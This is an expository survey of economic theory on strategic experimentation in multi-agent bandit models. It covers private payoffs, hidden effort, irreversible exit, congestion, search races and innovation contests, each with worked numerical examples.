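*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two agents who move alternately and see each other's choices but not each other's payoffs, much as colleagues often know what someone is working on but not how well it is going. An agent who has had a success uses the risky arm forever, so the agent's choices eventually reveal the success.

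This gives an unsuccessful agent a reason to continue. If he uses the risky arm once more, the other agent may suspect that he has had a success and experiment too. He will then learn the result of that experiment from what the other agent does next. The other agent allows for such bluffing but cannot rule out a real success. Renault and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium the agents make at least as many experiments as they would if payoffs were public.

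Suppose an experiment costs 1, a good arm pays 10 with probability 0.2, and the discount factor between an agent's own moves is 0.9. The agents initially believe the arm is good with probability 1/2, but it is bad. If payoffs are public, the agents make a total of 5 experiments in every equilibrium, while the social optimum is 7. If payoffs are private, they make between 7 and 14 in any equilibrium without randomisation. Renault and colleagues show that for some parameters this total can be close to twice the optimum, so keeping payoffs private can lead to too much experimentation instead of too little.

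The bounds apply only to equilibria in which agents hold reasonable beliefs. For example, an agent cannot take a colleague's return to the safe arm as proof that the colleague has had a success. For some starting beliefs, every such equilibrium involves randomisation, so the bounds do not apply.

### Effort that others cannot see

The opposite case, in which results are public and effort is hidden, fits many research teams. In Hu and Zou's (2025) *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models*, n agents divide their time in each period between safe work and a common project. A breakthrough by any agent ends the search and benefits them all.

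More time within a period raises the chance of a breakthrough at a diminishing rate, so the agents prefer to spread their efforts over several periods. Even a cooperative team then reduces its experimentation gradually instead of stopping at a cut-off. Without a breakthrough, its belief falls towards

(1 − δ) / [δλn(γ − 1)],

where δ is the discount factor and γ is the value of a good project relative to safe work. If the agents act separately, the limit is n times as high, the same as for a single agent. With δ = 0.9, λ = 1.5, γ = 2 and ten agents, the two limits are 0.0074 and 0.074.

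Hu and Zou find only one equilibrium, whereas there are many in continuous time, because diminishing returns give each agent a single best choice of effort. In this equilibrium, the team is as likely to make a breakthrough in the long run as an agent working alone, but it procrastinates. Even if everyone is certain that the project is good, a larger team does less total work per period, provided that a lone agent would not work on it full-time.

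Payments between the agents can correct this. In Hu and Zou's contract, if exactly one agent has the breakthrough in a period, each of the others pays him a fraction

(1 − δ) / [δγπλn e^(−λ(n−1)α)]

of the value of a good project, where π is the current belief and α is the time that each agent should spend on the project. Nobody pays if several agents succeed at once. The fraction rises as the team becomes more pessimistic but never exceeds (γ − 1)/γ, which is one half in the example. An agent then gains as much from extra work as the whole team would, so each chooses the efficient amount. The contract requires only that the agents can verify who succeeded, but they also have to agree on the starting belief and the signal rate, since the payments depend on both.

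### When quitting is final

An agent can free-ride by using the safe arm while others experiment, then resuming experimentation after one of them succeeds. Dinah Rosenberg, Antoine Salomon and Nicolas Vieille studied pairs of agents who cannot resume experimenting once they stop, and whose arms may be correlated without being identical. In their model, how much the agents experiment depends on the strength of the correlation and on whether they see each other's results.

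In the example with public results, each agent stops at a belief of 0.25 if the arms are independent, because his partner's results are irrelevant. If the arms are identical, both agents can continue to 0.167 in equilibrium, which is efficient. An agent who left earlier would get 0.5 for ever but lose the chance to benefit from his partner's success, so each agent has more reason to stay if the other does. They may miscoordinate, however, because they could also both stop at any given belief between 0.167 and 0.25.

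### One safe arm for two agents

In *Experimentation with Congestion* (Thomas, 2011), two agents again have separate risky arms. The arms are independent, so neither agent learns anything about his own arm from the other. The agents share one safe arm, which only one of them can use at a time. In one example, two new recruits can each try to do a task alone or ask for help from a manager who has time for only one of them.

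Suppose first that an agent who takes the safe arm has to keep it. A planner would make the agents experiment longer than they would alone, because the safe arm also serves as insurance for whoever is still experimenting. With the values used above and equal beliefs, she would keep both agents on their risky arms until their beliefs fell to 0.19 instead of 0.25. If one agent's belief were still 0.5, she would move the other to the safe arm when its belief fell to about 0.23, because the agent with the higher belief is less likely to need the safe arm.

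When the agents decide for themselves, they do the opposite. At equal beliefs below 1/2, whoever takes the safe arm gets 0.5 forever, and the other is left with a risky arm worth less than that. Each therefore wants to take the safe arm just before the other does, which pushes the switch earlier until it happens at a belief of 1/2, where both options are worth the same. The agents behave as if they did not care about the future, even though the Gittins index of each risky arm is 0.75 at that belief.

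If agents can leave the safe arm again, Thomas finds that the agent with the better prospects may interrupt his own experiments and occupy the safe arm for a while, which forces his rival to experiment. If the rival has a success, he no longer wants the safe arm, and the first agent can return to his risky arm knowing that the safe arm will remain available. Even if the rival has no success, the first agent eventually goes back to experimenting and leaves the safe arm to the rival. Thomas points out that this contradicts the intuition from standard bandit models, where a less promising arm never takes precedence over a more promising one.

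### Racing through many arms

Competition can also distort the order in which agents try the arms. In *Strategic Exploration*, Liu and Wong (2023) consider two players who search a large set of alternatives, at most one of which is good. The first to find it wins the whole prize. Neither player sees where the other has searched, and each could search the whole set in one unit of time.

A lone searcher would start with the most promising alternatives. In the race, a player who searched in a predictable order would lose, because the rival could examine each alternative just before he did. Both players therefore randomise. In the only equilibrium, each searches among the alternatives that are currently most likely to be good, allowing for the chance that the rival has already examined them. Searching lowers these probabilities while keeping them equal, so less promising alternatives gradually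 join the set.

Suppose that the good alternative certainly exists and is three times as likely to be in one half of the set as in the other. Each player at first searches at random in the better half, and by time 1/3 has examined two thirds of it. An alternative there that one player has not examined is now only a third as promising to him as it was, because his rival has examined it with probability 2/3. It is therefore no better than one in the other half, and from then on both players search everywhere, although neither has finished the better half. They find the good alternative by time 1/2 with probability 0.81, whereas they would have been certain to find it by then if they had divided the search between them.

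Liu and Wong show that even when all the alternatives are equally promising, the players can coordinate only if they face a short deadline. With a deadline at 3/4, for example, they can compete until time 1/2 and then divide the set of alternatives between them. Each then has just enough alternatives of his own to fill the remaining time, so he gains nothing by searching the other's part. With a deadline of 1 or more, each would run out of his own alternatives before the end, so he would want to search the other's part in advance, and the agreement would unravel.

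A player with less capacity covers the same range of alternatives as the stronger player rather than specialising in a few, but he never examines any of them with certainty. His presence slows discovery even when his capacity is very small, because the stronger player still has to guard against him.

The players also search too early. If the prize grows over time, for instance because a technology becomes safer, both would gain by waiting. But a player who searches early and finds nothing knows which alternatives to skip later, and in Liu and Wong's model this advantage rules out any agreement to wait.

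### Contests on a common project

A sponsor who wants agents to experiment can offer a prize. In Durandard's index contest, the principal tried one worker at a time and gave the prize to a worker who had proved himself on his own arm. Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu (2017) studied a sponsor who has several agents working at once on an innovation that may be impossible. Renault and colleagues report that hiding successes from the other contestants can be optimal under certain conditions. According to Hu and Zou, the two designs that can be best are a public contest in which the winner takes all and a hidden contest in which all successful agents share the prize equally.

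An example shows how hiding successes can help. Suppose two agents each start with a belief p = 1/2 that a project is feasible, and each has successes at rate λ = 2 if it is. Effort costs each agent 1 per unit of time, the prize is worth 2, and there is no discounting. In the public contest, the first agent to succeed wins the whole prize and the contest ends. An agent works as long as λp × 2 ≥ 1, so until p falls to 1/4. Since both agents' failures lower the belief, each works for only 0.27 units of time, and they miss a feasible innovation with probability 1/3.

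In the hidden contest, the sponsor announces the results at the end. An agent without a success does not know how the other is doing, so only his own failures discourage him. A late success may win him only half the prize, but it still wins something. If both agents stop at time T, his expected share after a success is (1 + e^(−2T))/2, and he is willing to continue until

2 × [e^(−2T)/(1 + e^(−2T))] × 2 × (1 + e^(−2T))/2 = 1.

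The solution is T = 0.35, and the agents now miss a feasible innovation with probability 1/4. The sponsor gets more experimentation for the same prize because the agents cannot see each other's failures. But some of the extra experimentation is wasted, since an agent may continue after the other has succeeded.
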